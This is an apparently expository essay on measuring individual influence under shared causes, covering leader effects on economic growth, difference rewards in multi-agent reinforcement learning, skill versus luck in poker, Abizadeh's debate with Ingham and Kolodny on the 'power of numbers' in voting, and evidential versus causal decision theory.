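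This is a large effect, but the evidence for it is fairly modest. If leaders made no difference, chance would produce a variance at least this high about 6% of the time. A second test, which ranked each change among those in other periods of the same country's history, gave a probability of 2%. The results were stronger among the 47 leaders who had held office for at least two years.

The effect also seemed to depend on the type of government. Among 29 autocrats, the variance was 62% higher than expected, which implies that one standard deviation in a leader's quality corresponds to 2.1 percentage points of growth a year. Among 22 democratic leaders, the variance was exactly what chance would produce. Jones and Olken conclude that leaders matter where institutions don't constrain them, though 22 deaths are too few to rule out a moderate effect in democracies.

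The method depends on the timing of the deaths being unrelated to the economy. Jones and Olken tried to predict the deaths from earlier growth and could not. A sudden death may also disrupt a country regardless of who the leader was, so they repeated the tests without the first one or two years under the new leader. The variance remained about 30% higher than expected, but with two years left out, the ranking test no longer gave clear evidence of an effect across all leaders.

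### Reshuffling the leaders

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, developed a test that uses every change of leader, not only deaths. They measure how well the identity of the leader accounts for growth, then shuffle the order of each country's leaders, keeping each leader's length of tenure, and measure again. For example, suppose growth was 5%, 5% and 1% over three years, with leader A in office for the first two and leader B for the third. The leaders' averages, 5% and 1%, match the record perfectly. If B had served first, B's average would be 5% and A's would be 3%, which fits less well. It takes many such comparisons to show that changes in growth tend to coincide with changes of leader.

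Shuffling is necessary because leaders appear to matter even when they don't. Berry and Fowler found that the identity of the mayor accounted for 61% of the variation in employment growth in large American cities. After they shuffled the mayors' terms at random, the figure was still 61%. Employment growth differs between cities and tends to stay high or low for years, so any division of the record into terms of office will group similar years together.

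For national leaders between 1876 and 2010, the real terms of office accounted for 27.5% of the variation in economic growth, and the shuffled terms accounted for 24.4% on average. Only 3 of 1,000 shuffles accounted for more than the real terms did. Berry and Fowler used simulations to interpret the gap, and they attribute about 24% of the variation in growth within countries to leaders. They conclude that a leader one standard deviation above average adds 1.5 percentage points to growth, which is "nearly identical" to Jones and Olken's figure.

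Berry and Fowler seem to have reached 1.5 points by multiplying the standard deviation of growth, 6 points, by 0.24. If 24% is a share of the variance, they should have multiplied by its square root, which gives 2.9 points. However, they say that a simulated leader effect one-ninth as large as the random noise explains a tenth of the variation, which suggests that their percentages are ratios of standard deviations. If so, leaders account for about 9% of the variance and the effect is about 1.8 points. Both methods indicate that leaders matter, but their estimates may be further apart than Berry and Fowler claim.

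Studies disagree about whether leaders' effects differ between democracies and autocracies. Berry and Fowler found little evidence of leader effects in countries that were always democratic, and stronger evidence in autocracies and in countries that changed between the two. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, found that leaders in autocracies were no more likely than those in democracies to have a statistically significant effect on growth. Leaders in democracies may do important work even if they make no detectable difference. Elections may choose people of similar ability, and methods based on deaths or shuffling cannot detect a contribution that every leader makes equally. IMPACT has the same limitation when all team members do their best.

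We can also infer little about a particular leader from evidence about leaders in general. Easterly and Pennings estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant. They also found that average growth during a leader's time in office, which voters and journalists usually look at, was "largely useless" as a measure of that leader's contribution.

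Berry and Fowler's test has a weakness that tests based on leaders' deaths avoid. If employers dismiss leaders after bad luck, changes of leader will coincide with changes in results even if the leaders have no effect. In American professional football, winning one standard deviation more games in a season lowers a coach's probability of leaving by 13 percentage points, from a base of 24%. Berry and Fowler simulated this kind of dismissal in each setting and found that it produced few additional false alarms. Their tests show clear effects for sports coaches but little evidence that chief executives affect their companies' performance, so it is harder to defend paying executives for luck.

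### Rerunning a game with the same draws

We can observe a country's history only once, but we can run a simulation as often as we like. If we save its random draws, we can reuse them in another run and change one action. Statisticians call this the method of common random numbers. Suppose a good year adds 6 to a team's result, effort adds 3 in good years and 1 in bad ones, and each run also has its own random noise. The next table shows four draws, each run once with effort and once without.

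| Draw | Year | Noise | Result with effort | Result without effort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | +4 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | Bad | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | Bad | +5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | Good | −7 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

The noise cancels out in every difference, so the average difference of 2 is the true average effect. If we had run each draw only once, we would have needed luck to get close to it. Making the effort only in draws 1 and 3 would give averages of 9.5 with the effort and −1.5 without it, an apparent effect of 11. Making it only in draws 2 and 4 would give an apparent effect of −7.

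Using the same draws in the runs with and without effort can take much less computer time. If the noise had a standard deviation of 10, we would need about 5,600 separate runs with effort and as many without to estimate the effect with a standard error of 0.2. With the same draws in both runs, 25 pairs would be enough.

Rerunning each game once is also enough to tell the referee's coin from the obedient messenger, which no quantity of records could do. We save a round in which the coin landed heads, rerun it but make Ann shout "tails", and find that everyone still wins. If we do the same to the obedient messenger, everyone loses.

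We have to decide what counts as the same luck. In a card game, we could keep the order of the deck fixed, but if one player takes an extra card, everyone who draws later gets a different one. We could instead decide in advance which cards each player will receive. A simulation that takes its random numbers from a single list has the same problem, because an action that uses one extra number shifts all the later ones. Giving each chance event its own saved number avoids this. The simulation must also resemble the real situation, since a rerun shows only what would have happened under the rules the programmer wrote.

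### Crediting agents in simulated teams

Researchers who train teams of AI agents on a shared reward use the same idea. From the team's actual reward, they subtract what the team would have received if one agent had taken a default action, and they call the result that agent's difference reward. In the counting-heads game with a hundred players, the other ninety-nine coins vary so much that an agent learning from the shared payoff would need many rounds to notice that heads is better. If the default is tails, the agent's difference reward is 1 for heads and 0 for tails in every round.

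Calculating a difference reward requires either a simulator that can replay the situation or a good model of the reward. COMA compares an action with the agent's usual ones, using a trained neural network to estimate what the alternatives would have produced. These estimates may be poor for actions that the agents rarely took in training, which is another instance of the positivity problem.

Both methods also hold the other agents' current actions fixed, so they can miss an action that helps by changing what teammates do next. In *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) propose a measure for this kind of help. It needs no reward, only each trained agent's probabilities of choosing its actions.

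In one example, two agents on a grid must both reach a target. If the first steps on a key, a lock opens and gives the second a better route. The second agent becomes more likely to take that route, and the first gets credit for the change. When several agents act at once, the method applies their chosen actions one at a time, each as an outside intervention. After each action, it records how the preferences of teammates who have yet to act have changed. It then averages these changes over the possible orders, much as the Shapley value does, and over time.

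Selmonaj and colleagues credit actions that make teammates more certain about what to do, or that bring agents' preferences closer together. They report that the credited behaviour tends to make success more likely in their tests. This need not hold elsewhere, because an agent can also make its teammates more certain about a wrong choice. If we know the team's reward and can rerun the simulation, a safer method is to change the action, let the teammates respond and measure how the reward changes. The new measure is more useful when success is hard to define or measure.

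### Splitting a game between skill and chance

Another way to analyse a game is to split the variance in its results into a part due to chance and a part due to the players. This matters in practice because the legality of online poker in American states can depend on whether poker is mainly a game of skill. Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, measure the part due to chance as the variance of the expected result given all the chance events. In poker, this means averaging a player's profit over many imaginary replays with the same cards, then measuring how much that average varies from one deal to another.

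They applied this to about 150,000 two-player hands against DeepStack, a poker program, including 45,000 played by professionals. They trained a neural network to predict a player's profit from the cards and measured how much its predictions varied. For most players, the cards accounted for 0% to 2% of the variance in profit per hand. One player's figure was 48.5%, but it came from only 76 hands.

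Luck can matter in poker even if chance accounts for little of the variance by Cloud and Laber's measure. They go too far when they write in their summary that the cards have "little influence" on the outcome of each hand, as their own example of rock-paper-scissors shows. In that example, a machine picks one side's moves at random. If the human player also picks at random, the expected result is the same whatever the machine does, so by this measure chance accounts for none of the variance. Yet changing the machine's move would always change the result. The measure is the first-order Sobol index for chance, which misses interactions here just as it does in the parity game. The figures for poker also depend on the neural network, because one that had learned little about the cards would make similar predictions for every deal, which would make chance's share small.

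A small share means the cards alone seldom give one player a large advantage on average. Most of the variance comes from the players' choices and how those choices combine with the cards. Cloud and Laber therefore suggest a one-sided legal test. If chance alone accounts for more than half of the variance, a court could reasonably call it a game of chance, but a smaller share would not prove that it is a game of skill.

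We can measure the effect of a single bet on the profit by rerunning the hand with that bet changed and the cards and the players' random choices kept fixed. A single bet can decide a hand even though bets and cards each account for little of the variance on their own. Judging a player's decision therefore requires the rerun rather than the share of variance, which is what we need to check whether the deals are fair.

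### Signs that a shared cause remains

When rerunning is impossible, an analyst can rarely be sure they have removed all of a shared variable's influence. The following signs suggest that some remains.

- Too many people appear influential. If a hundred people each have a correlation of 0.3 with the result, their squared correlations sum to 9, far above the limit of 1 for independent actions.
- Randomly reassigned people appear to matter as much as the real ones, as the mayors did. The apparent effect then comes from lasting differences between places or periods, or from fitting the noise in the data.
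- The impact appears before the person arrives. Jones and Olken repeated their test with all the dates moved five or six years earlier, and found no unusual changes in growth. If they had found some, the deaths could not have been the explanation.
- The estimate keeps shrinking as the measure of the shared variable improves, as it did with more accurate newspapers in the good-year example. An estimate that is still falling with the best available measure is probably too high, unless the new measure is itself a consequence of the action.

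## Whether like-minded voters give an individual more power

A cause shared by many people can make each of them look more influential than they are, but the philosopher Arash Abizadeh argues that in an election it can also give them power. If your social position disposes you and most other voters to want the same things, he thinks you have more power than someone whose position disposes most voters to want the opposite of what they want, even if nobody influences anybody else's vote.

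The standard case is a persistent minority. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, imagine 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters who regularly hold a referendum on white supremacy. Everyone has one vote. Each time, all the white voters vote for the measure and all the black voters vote against it, so it always passes. The black voters clearly have a complaint, but there is a dispute about whether part of it is that each black voter has less power than each white voter.

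The usual measures show no difference in power between the white and black voters. Every voter has the same Penrose–Banzhaf index, and everyone's pivotal probability is zero because the proposal passes by about a million votes. On Barry's view, the white voters are therefore luckier than the black voters but no more powerful. Abizadeh rejects this view of power in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), where he argues that political equality sometimes requires departures from strict majority rule, such as federalism.

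### The case for the power of numbers

*The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh, 2023) defines social power as a person's capacity to bring about an outcome with the assistance of some people and despite the resistance of others, so other people's help can make a person powerful. Abizadeh opposes a tradition going back to Max Weber in which social power always means overcoming resistance. The helpers may act on a joint intention, adjust strategically to one another or coordinate without any strategy. A member of a lasting majority has no power over the other members, since he can't give them orders, but he has power with them because they want the same outcome and help him get it.

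In *Partners and Patients*, a reply published in the same issue of the journal, Niko Kolodny (2023) objects that this definition counts all power exercised through action as social, presumably because Abizadeh allows the lists of helpers and resisters to be empty. Kolodny would keep the helpers but replace the resisters with the people the outcome affects. Abizadeh and Kolodny therefore agree that people can have power together, but disagree about how much each person has.

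Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, gives credit for votes that were not needed. He describes three assassins who push a car over a cliff with their victim in the trunk. Any two could have done it, but none could have done it alone. No single push was necessary, yet each assassin helped to kill the victim. Each push belongs to two of the three pairs that would have been enough, so Abizadeh calls it a partial cause. He treats a redundant vote for the winning side in the same way. A pivotal vote has an efficacy of 1, a vote for the losing side has 0, and a redundant winning vote has a value in between.

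Abizadeh and Vetta (2024), in *A recursive measure of voting power that satisfies reasonable postulates*, interpret the in-between values with a random walk that starts from the votes people cast. When all votes have equal weight, the winners switch sides one at a time, in random order, until one more switch would change the result. Those still on the winning side are then pivotal. If k people voted for the winning side and m votes would have been enough, each of the k has an m/k chance of ending up pivotal, and this chance is the efficacy of their vote. For a unanimous vote of three people it is 2/3, the figure given in the paper's 2021 version.

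A voter's power is then the expected efficacy of the vote. In *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, Abizadeh calculates the voter's efficacy for each possible pattern of votes and weights it by the probability of that pattern. In the referendum, the winning side needs 1,500,001 votes and gets 2,000,001, so each white voter has an efficacy of about 0.75, while each black voter has an efficacy of 0.

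Now suppose the two groups also take opposite sides on every other question, and the majority votes yes half the time. The measures are then as follows.

| Measure | Member of the majority | Member of the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 0 |
| Observed difference | 1 | −1 |
| Pivotal probability | 0 | 0 |
| Expected efficacy, given the votes people cast | 0.75 | 0 |

Unlike the observed difference, expected efficacy gives no credit to a bystander who has no vote but always agrees with the majority. But when all votes have equal weight, everyone on the winning side has the same efficacy, so any difference between two voters must come from how often each wins and by what margin. The measure is close to a success rate that gives more weight to narrow wins, and Barry could fairly ask whether it just measures luck.

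In a passage that Ingham and Kolodny quote, Abizadeh says that a voter has the power of numbers if, over a broad range of issues, a majority would support whatever that voter supports. Such a voter would still win if he wanted the opposite, unlike a voter who is merely lucky and happens to want what is going to happen.

This is why Abizadeh defines the minority by social position, such as language, ethnicity, race, class or geography. If we instead defined it as the people who oppose white supremacy, imagining that one of them supported it would take her out of the minority, and the inequality would disappear. Her race doesn't change with her preferences, so the comparison still makes sense when the minority is defined by race. The definition is also meant to exclude political eccentrics, such as libertarians and Bolsheviks, who lose most votes because few people agree with them. Abizadeh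 thinks it would be absurd to compensate them for this in the name of democratic equality.

### What would happen if one person voted differently

Ingham and Kolodny accept partial efficacy for the sake of argument, and assume that everyone votes secretly and at the same time, so that no vote can affect another. If a white voter had voted against white supremacy, the other two million would still have voted for it, and his efficacy would have been 0. If a black voter had voted for it, she would have been one of 2,000,002 winners, and her efficacy would have been 0.75, less than a millionth below that of a white voter who votes for it. Each of them could therefore cast a vote with an efficacy of about 0.75 or one with an efficacy of 0, so their power is practically equal.

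Someone might object that white voters always vote alike, so if one of them had voted against the proposal, the others would have too. Ingham and Kolodny reply with an example of two newspapers that always report the same events. When a scandal breaks, both are certain to cover it, but it doesn't follow that if one had ignored it, the other would have too.

We find a difference in power only if we use a backtracking counterfactual, which supposes that a person had acted differently because the earlier causes of the act had been different. On this reasoning, a white voter could have opposed white supremacy only if the social conditions that formed his preferences had been different. Those conditions would also have changed the other white voters' preferences, so he would still have won. An ordinary counterfactual, like an intervention, keeps history the same until the vote and changes only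 that vote. A backtracking counterfactual also changes the shared social conditions, so it reproduces the observed difference.

Ingham and Kolodny think that backtracking has no place in judgments about power. They give the example of Jones, who reads the weather forecast each morning and prays for rain whenever it predicts rain, and only then. Rain is therefore likely on days when he prays and unlikely on days when he doesn't. Jones can't make it rain, since on any particular morning the chance of rain would be the same whether he prayed or not. But backtracking implies that he can, because if he had prayed on a dry day, it would have been because the forecast predicted rain, and rain would then have been likely.

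In Ingham and Kolodny's second example, a boss threatens to fire anyone who votes for a union if the proposal fails, so nobody votes for it. If one worker had voted for the union, this might have been because the boss had never made the threat. In that case everyone else would have voted for it too, and it would have passed. By this reasoning each worker has the power, with the others, to get a union, which Ingham and Kolodny call "a cruel joke in the mouth of the boss". They don't deny that the workers have this power as a group. But with the threat in place, a worker who voted for the union would have been fired, and the proposal would still have failed.

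The union example is the more damaging of the two because it has the features Abizadeh relies on: the votes are correlated, they have a common social cause, and the workers don't influence one another. Anyone who thinks the power of numbers is real in the referendum has to explain why it isn't real in the factory.

Even if we allow backtracking, it may not give the answer Abizadeh needs. A white voter might have voted against white supremacy because regular conversations with a colleague had changed his mind. The other white voters would then have voted as before, and he would have lost. It is hard to say which of these alternative histories is closer to the real one. Ingham and Kolodny add that the black voters' complaint doesn't seem to depend on the answer.

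They also reject a better argument for backtracking, which is that a measure of the power people have because of their social position shouldn't depend on the circumstances of one particular vote. We can meet that requirement by measuring a person's power separately in each set of circumstances and averaging the results, as in back-door adjustment, without asking what the circumstances would probably have been if the person had voted differently. If having like-minded voters gives a person no extra power in any one set of circumstances, it gives them none on average.

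### A minority voter with more power

Ingham and Kolodny also construct a case in which a voter who usually loses has more power than one who usually wins. Five people decide by majority vote, and a variable S, either 1 or 0, influences all of them. Voter 1 belongs to a structural minority and the other four to a structural majority. When S = 1, voter 1 supports the proposal and voters 4 and 5 oppose it. Voters 2 and 3 join voter 1 with probability p, and otherwise join voters 4 and 5. When S = 0, everyone's preferences reverse. For example, S might determine whether the proposal would benefit voter 1 at the expense of voters 4 and 5, or the reverse. Voters 2 and 3 might side with voter 1 only when the campaign hasn't been about race.

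If p is below 1/2, voter 1 loses most of the time and voter 5 wins most of the time. Suppose S = 1 in a particular vote. Three votes are enough to win, so a winning vote has an efficacy of 1 if it is one of three, 3/4 if it is one of four, and 3/5 if it is one of five. We calculate the expected efficacy of each vote that voters 1 and 5 could cast, holding S and everyone else's votes fixed.

- If voter 1 votes for the proposal, she wins by three to two with probability p and otherwise loses by four to one. Her expected efficacy is p.
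- If she votes against it, she wins by three to two with probability p, and otherwise everyone votes against it. Her expected efficacy is p + 3/5(1 − p), which is 3/5 + 2/5p.
- If voter 5 votes for the proposal, he wins by four to one with probability p and otherwise loses by three to two. His expected efficacy is 3/4p.
- If he votes against it, he loses by three to two with probability p and otherwise wins by four to one. His expected efficacy is 3/4(1 − p).

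| Vote cast | Voter 1 | Voter 5 | Voter 1 when p = 0.2 | Voter 5 when p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the proposal | p | 3/4p | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Against the proposal | 3/5 + 2/5p | 3/4(1 − p) | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Voting for the proposal is always more efficacious for voter 1 than for voter 5. Voting against it is more efficacious for her if

3/5 + 2/5p > 3/4(1 − p),

which simplifies to p > 3/23, or about 13%. Above that value, each of voter 1's possible votes has more efficacy than the same vote by voter 5, so she must have more power. With p = 0.2, she has more power although she loses 80% of the time. The same calculation applies when S = 0, with "for" and "against" exchanged. Below 3/23, each voter is ahead on one of the two votes, so the comparison has no clear winner. Ingham and Kolodny show that the result doesn't depend on Abizadeh's exact numbers. Some threshold below 1/2 exists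 for any measure that gives winning votes positive efficacy and gives more of it to narrower wins.

Part of voter 1's advantage is odd. When p = 0.2, her vote against the proposal has an efficacy of 0.68, but 0.48 of this comes from cases where the other four voters also vote against it and would have defeated it without her. She gets this credit because the measure counts redundant votes, which was Abizadeh's idea, not his critics'. Her advantage is simpler to see in the probability of being pivotal. Voter 1 is pivotal with probability p, because she is needed whenever voters 2 and 3 join her. Voter 5 is never pivotal, because his side either loses by one vote or wins with a vote to spare.

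With backtracking, a different vote by voter 1 would mean that S had been different too, so both of her votes would have an expected efficacy of p, and both of voter 5's would have 3/4(1 − p). When p = 0.2, these are 0.2 and 0.6, so the ranking changes. Voter 5 is now ahead whenever p is below 3/7, or about 43%. For any p between 3/23 and 3/7, whether the minority voter has more or less power depends on whether we let S change with her vote.

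### Political eccentrics

Ingham and Kolodny don't think that defining the minority by social position excludes the eccentrics. We can ask what would happen if someone who is actually in the minority had different preferences, even if her preferences are what put her there. Similarly, if the median grade in a class is a B, we can ask what would happen if every student got better than the median, meaning better than a B. The question is incoherent only if "the median" refers to the median in that imagined case.

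They imagine 1,000,000 people who vote however the leaders of a Bolshevik party advise, and 2,000,001 who vote against whatever the leaders advise. With backtracking, a follower would have voted differently only if the leaders had given different advice. The opponents would then have switched too, so the follower would still have lost. The followers thus lack the power of numbers as much as any racial minority does, and would deserve the same compensation.

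A majority that lasts a single day would also have the power of numbers. Suppose a briefly popular singer's fans are in the majority on the day of a vote about whether to hold a day in the singer's honour, and they vote however the singer wants. With backtracking, each fan has more power than each non-fan, although the difference will be gone by the next vote.

Abizadeh could answer that few eccentrics are like these Bolsheviks. Most people who vote against libertarian policies dislike the policies, and wouldn't change their votes to oppose a libertarian who came to agree with them. The libertarian could join the majority by changing her mind, which seems a good reason not to compensate her. But a black voter in the referendum could also join the majority that way, because the white voters support white supremacy for what it gives them and would hardly abandon it if black voters came to favour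 it. The important question is whether the majority would change its votes if the minority did, and a definition based on social position can't settle that.

If we reject backtracking, neither the libertarian nor the black voter lacks individual power just because they always lose. We then need no special rule for eccentrics, but we still have to explain why the black voter has the stronger complaint.

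### Getting what one wants without acting

Abizadeh doesn't seem to have published a direct reply to Ingham and Kolodny. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* acknowledges their comments on drafts but doesn't cite their article. It does defend what Abizadeh calls elicitory power, which may avoid some of their objections because it works through a person's preferences and doesn't require that person to act. One example is a mafia boss whose men guess his wishes and carry them out without being told.

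In that example the boss's preferences cause what his men do. Abizadeh extends the idea to people whose preferences cause nothing. He describes the owner of a small business who wants low taxes but can't move away because of his family. The government keeps taxes low because hundreds of other owners would leave if it raised them. Later, businesses come to depend on highly educated workers, and all the owners want higher taxes to pay for schools. The government raises taxes, and the owner who can't move again gets what he wants. Abizadeh counts this as power because the outcome varies systematically with the owner's preferences. By contrast, you benefit but have no power if your neighbour happens to splash water on your parched garden and would have done so whatever you wanted.

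This version handles the union vote better. Even if all the workers want a union, they don't get one. The outcome doesn't follow their preferences, so Abizadeh's test correctly gives them no power over it.

But the business owner's power still depends on backtracking. If he alone came to want better schools, taxes would stay low. They would rise only if something changed the other owners' preferences as well as his. A courtier might also always learn what the king has decided and then come to want it. If the king had decided differently, the courtier would have wanted something different, so with backtracking the outcome varies with the courtier's preferences as reliably as with the king's. Abizadeh could exclude preferences that people form by learning what is going to happen. The business owner would pass that stricter test, but he still couldn't use his supposed power to change anything.

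Abizadeh accepts some of the consequences. He suspects that it is inappropriate to resent someone whose power comes only from sharing other people's preferences, though we might still ask them to help prevent future harm, much as we would ask someone who was lucky. The disagreement is partly about the word "power". Abizadeh uses it to mean a capacity to obtain what one might want, whatever produces the outcome. Ingham and Kolodny ask what a person's own action would change, and only their question is about that individual's impact on the result.

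### What is wrong with always losing

Ingham and Kolodny also doubt that democracy requires equal power when the measure of power takes account of how people actually vote. Swing voters have more of this power than loyal supporters of a party, even when the differences come from race or class, but few people think this makes an election undemocratic. To keep everyone's power equal, a country would also have to adjust its institutions as voting habits changed.

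Ingham and Kolodny give an example in which a duty to keep power equal would also discourage people from thinking for themselves. Three voters always vote alike because of their social position, for either side equally often. Voter 1 then frees himself from this influence and votes independently, while the other two still vote as a pair. Ingham and Kolodny give a unanimous vote an efficacy of 1/3, which appears to be a slip, because the recursive measure gives 2/3. Using 2/3, voter 1's expected efficacy is 1/3, since half the time he makes the vote unanimous and half the time he loses. Given the votes they cast, each of the others has 5/6, the average of 2/3 and 1. All three had 2/3 before, so voter 1 has halved his power and increased the others' by forming his own opinions. A duty to keep power equal would therefore give him a reason not to form them.

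If individual power doesn't explain the black voters' complaint, the power of groups might. White supremacy would have failed if all the white voters had voted against it, but no change in the black voters' votes could have had that effect. This comparison doesn't need backtracking, because we simply suppose that the whole group voted differently, without asking what would have led its members to do so.

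But the difference between the groups doesn't carry over to their individual members. *Groups Can Make a Difference* (Beisbart 2008) again measures a voter's power by the critical groups that he or she could join. In the referendum, 500,001 white voters would have to switch to defeat the proposal. A white voter therefore needs 500,000 allies, and a black voter needs 500,001 because her own vote adds nothing. Under a stricter rule that counted only groups in which every member is needed, the black voter would have no power, but mainly because she is already voting against the proposal.

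We also can't tell from a group's power whether that group matters. The Bolsheviks' opponents have as much power over the Bolsheviks as the white voters have over the black voters. Ingham and Kolodny suggest that the balance of power between groups may matter especially in societies with a history of injustice between those groups. That is plausible, but then the history explains more of the complaint than the size of the groups does.

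They mention two other explanations, and both help. The first is that the policy itself subordinates black voters, which distinguishes them from the Bolsheviks without any theory of power. This wouldn't cover a linguistic minority that loses every vote about harmless matters such as school holidays and the sites of parks. The second explanation would, because members of that minority can complain that they never get what they want while their neighbours always do. In the referendum both complaints apply, along with the one about group power, and none of the three requires an individual black voter to have less power than an individual white one.

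The remedy depends on which explanation we choose. *Direct democratic majority rule as a permanent solution* (Stojanović 2026), a conference paper answering Abizadeh, proposes frequent referendums instead of institutions that limit majority rule. Stojanović argues that everyone has several identities, so people who lose as members of a linguistic minority will sometimes win as parents, tenants or rural residents. His claim that nobody would then lose every time goes too far, because new questions may produce the same two sides if language, religion and class all divide a population along the same line. Where the divisions cross, his proposal would let members of the minority win more often without giving anyone's vote extra weight.

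## Choosing an action that is only evidence of the outcome

A person who knows that an action is correlated with good outcomes still has to choose whether to take it, whatever we decide about power. In the referee's game, players who shout "heads" always win. Does that give Ann a reason to shout it?

It gives her none if she has seen the coin, because both words are then worth the same. Suppose instead that she has to shout without seeing it. She knows from a long record that players in her position still always shout the side that came up. They unconsciously pick up a hint, perhaps from the referee's face, that determines which word they say. Ann can't detect the hint, and before she considers what to shout, she thinks heads and tails are equally likely.

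Decision theorists disagree about what each word is worth to her. Evidential decision theory weights the possible results by their probability given the act:

evidential expected utility of a = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s),

where s runs over the possible states of the world, here the two sides of the coin, and u(a, s) is the value to Ann of doing a in state s. The coin has certainly landed heads if she shouts "heads" and tails if she shouts "tails", so "heads" is worth 1 and "tails" is worth 0.

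Causal decision theory weights the results by the probabilities of states that the act cannot affect. In the form that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms gave it around 1980,

causal expected utility of a = Σ P(k) × u(a, k),

where each k describes everything relevant that Ann cannot now influence, including how the result depends on what she does. If k leaves something to chance, u(a, k) is an average over the possible results. Nothing Ann shouts can turn the coin over, so each side keeps its probability of 1/2 and each word is worth 1/2. In both theories the probabilities can depend on the option, but causal decision theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, takes this dependence to be causal and not merely evidential.

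The evidential values differ by 1, which is the observed difference, and the causal values differ by 0, which is the interventional difference. The causal formula is back-door adjustment with k in place of ω, except that the probabilities are Ann's own beliefs.

Both theories need to handle states that the act affects. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She lists two states, passing and failing, and finds that not studying is better in both because she has more fun. Her mistake is to ignore the effect of studying on whether she passes. Suppose passing is worth 10, fun is worth 1, and studying raises her chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.9. Studying then has an expected value of 9, compared with 3 for not studying. Evidential theory gets this right by using the probability of passing given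 each option, and causal theory does so by using states that studying doesn't affect, such as whether the exam is one that she would pass only if she studied.

### The smoking lesion

The standard example of a disagreement between the theories is the smoking lesion, in which smoking does not cause lung cancer. In the version in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, a gene variant causes both smoking and cancer by separate mechanisms. You slightly prefer smoking to not smoking, but strongly prefer not getting cancer. Should you smoke?

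Suppose half the population has the gene, and half of those who have it get cancer, while nobody else does. The gene produces an urge to smoke, which 90% of carriers and 10% of other people have. Of the people with the urge, 90% smoke, compared with 10% of those without it. Cancer is worth −100 to you and smoking is worth 1.

With these numbers, 82% of smokers and 18% of non-smokers carry the gene, so the probability of cancer is 0.41 for smokers and 0.09 for non-smokers. Under evidential theory, smoking has a value of −41 + 1 = −40 and abstaining has a value of −9, so the theory seems to favor abstaining. But abstaining can't remove the gene, so causal theory uses a cancer probability of 0.25 for both choices. This gives smoking a value of −24 and abstaining −25, which favors smoking. According to the commentary, almost everyone thinks the advice to abstain is wrong.

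The usual reply on behalf of evidential theory, which Ahmed endorses, is the tickle defence. If the gene makes people smoke by giving them an urge, or "tickle", you can notice the urge before you decide. Among people with the urge, 90% of smokers and 90% of non-smokers carry the gene. Noticing the urge is bad news, but smoking then gives you no further evidence that you carry the gene.

| What you know about yourself | Smoking, evidential | Abstaining, evidential | Smoking, causal | Abstaining, causal |
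|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the urge | −40 | −9 | −24 | −25 |
| You have the urge | −44 | −45 | −44 | −45 |
| You don't have the urge | −4 | −5 | −4 | −5 |

The urge plays the same role as the sales forecast that the worker acted on in the good-year example. Ann could use the same defence if she noticed that "heads" had come to mind. That thought would be her evidence that the coin had landed heads, and she would expect to win whichever word she then shouted.

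The defence fails if the person doesn't notice the inclination, as in Ann's case. Ellery Eells, who developed the defence, argued that a common cause can influence a deliberate choice only through the person's beliefs and desires, and assumed that a rational person knows them. Later versions weaken this assumption by letting people discover their leanings as they deliberate. But someone whose choice comes from a hint she never notices still won't discover her leaning this way.

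It also fails if the cause affects whether people act on their urges. Suppose the gene also weakens willpower, so that 90% of carriers who feel the urge give in to it, but only half of non-carriers who feel it do. Then 94% of those who feel the urge and smoke have the gene, compared with 64% of those who feel it and abstain. Evidential theory again recommends abstaining, which has an expected value of about −32, compared with −46 for smoking. You might notice that the urge is hard to resist, but you can't observe the last step of your decision before you take it.

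*Metatickles and Ratificationism* raises an objection that applies even if deliberation removes all such misleading evidence. Eells concluded that the two theories will then agree, and they do when the rational act is better in every state, as smoking is here by one point. But many choices have no such option, and the paper argues that in some of them the process Eells described would settle on the wrong act.

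The correlation may also not apply to you, because the people in the data mostly smoked or abstained according to whether they felt like smoking. If you abstain because you have read about the gene and want to belong to the healthier group, your choice is weaker evidence about your genes than their choices were about theirs.

### A predictor and a near-copy

Evidentialists usually try to explain away their theory's advice about the smoking lesion, but many defend its advice in Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has already put $1 million in the opaque box if he expected you to take only that one, and left it empty if he expected you to take both. In the table, m is the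 probability you assign, before you choose, to the opaque box containing the $1 million.

| Choice | If the opaque box is full | If it is empty | Evidential expected value | Causal expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 | $900,000 | m × $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 | m × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

Evidential theory recommends taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, because the slightly better chance at the million outweighs the certain thousand. Causal theory recommends taking both boxes even if the predictor is almost never wrong.

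Evidentialists point out that people who take one box average $900,000, while those who take both average $101,000, and they ask why anyone who wants money would follow a theory that recommends taking both. Causal theorists reply that this compares people who faced different boxes. Among those who faced a full box, the ones who took both left with $1,000 more, and the same is true among those who faced an empty one. The predictor rewards people for being the sort who take one box, but he has already decided whether to reward you by the time you choose.

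The causal reply seems right about the choice itself, for the same reason that we compare the worker's years with and without effort only within the same kind of year. A friend who could see into both boxes would want you to take both, whatever was inside. Evidentialists would agree with the friend if they could look too, because they would then know the contents and their choice could not be further evidence about them. Their recommendation to take one box depends on the predictor knowing something about you that you don't know yet. But the one-boxers' wealth does show the benefit of being someone the predictor expects to take one box. If you could bind yourself to take one box before the predictor made his forecast, both theories would tell you to do it, because your commitment would cause him to fill the box.

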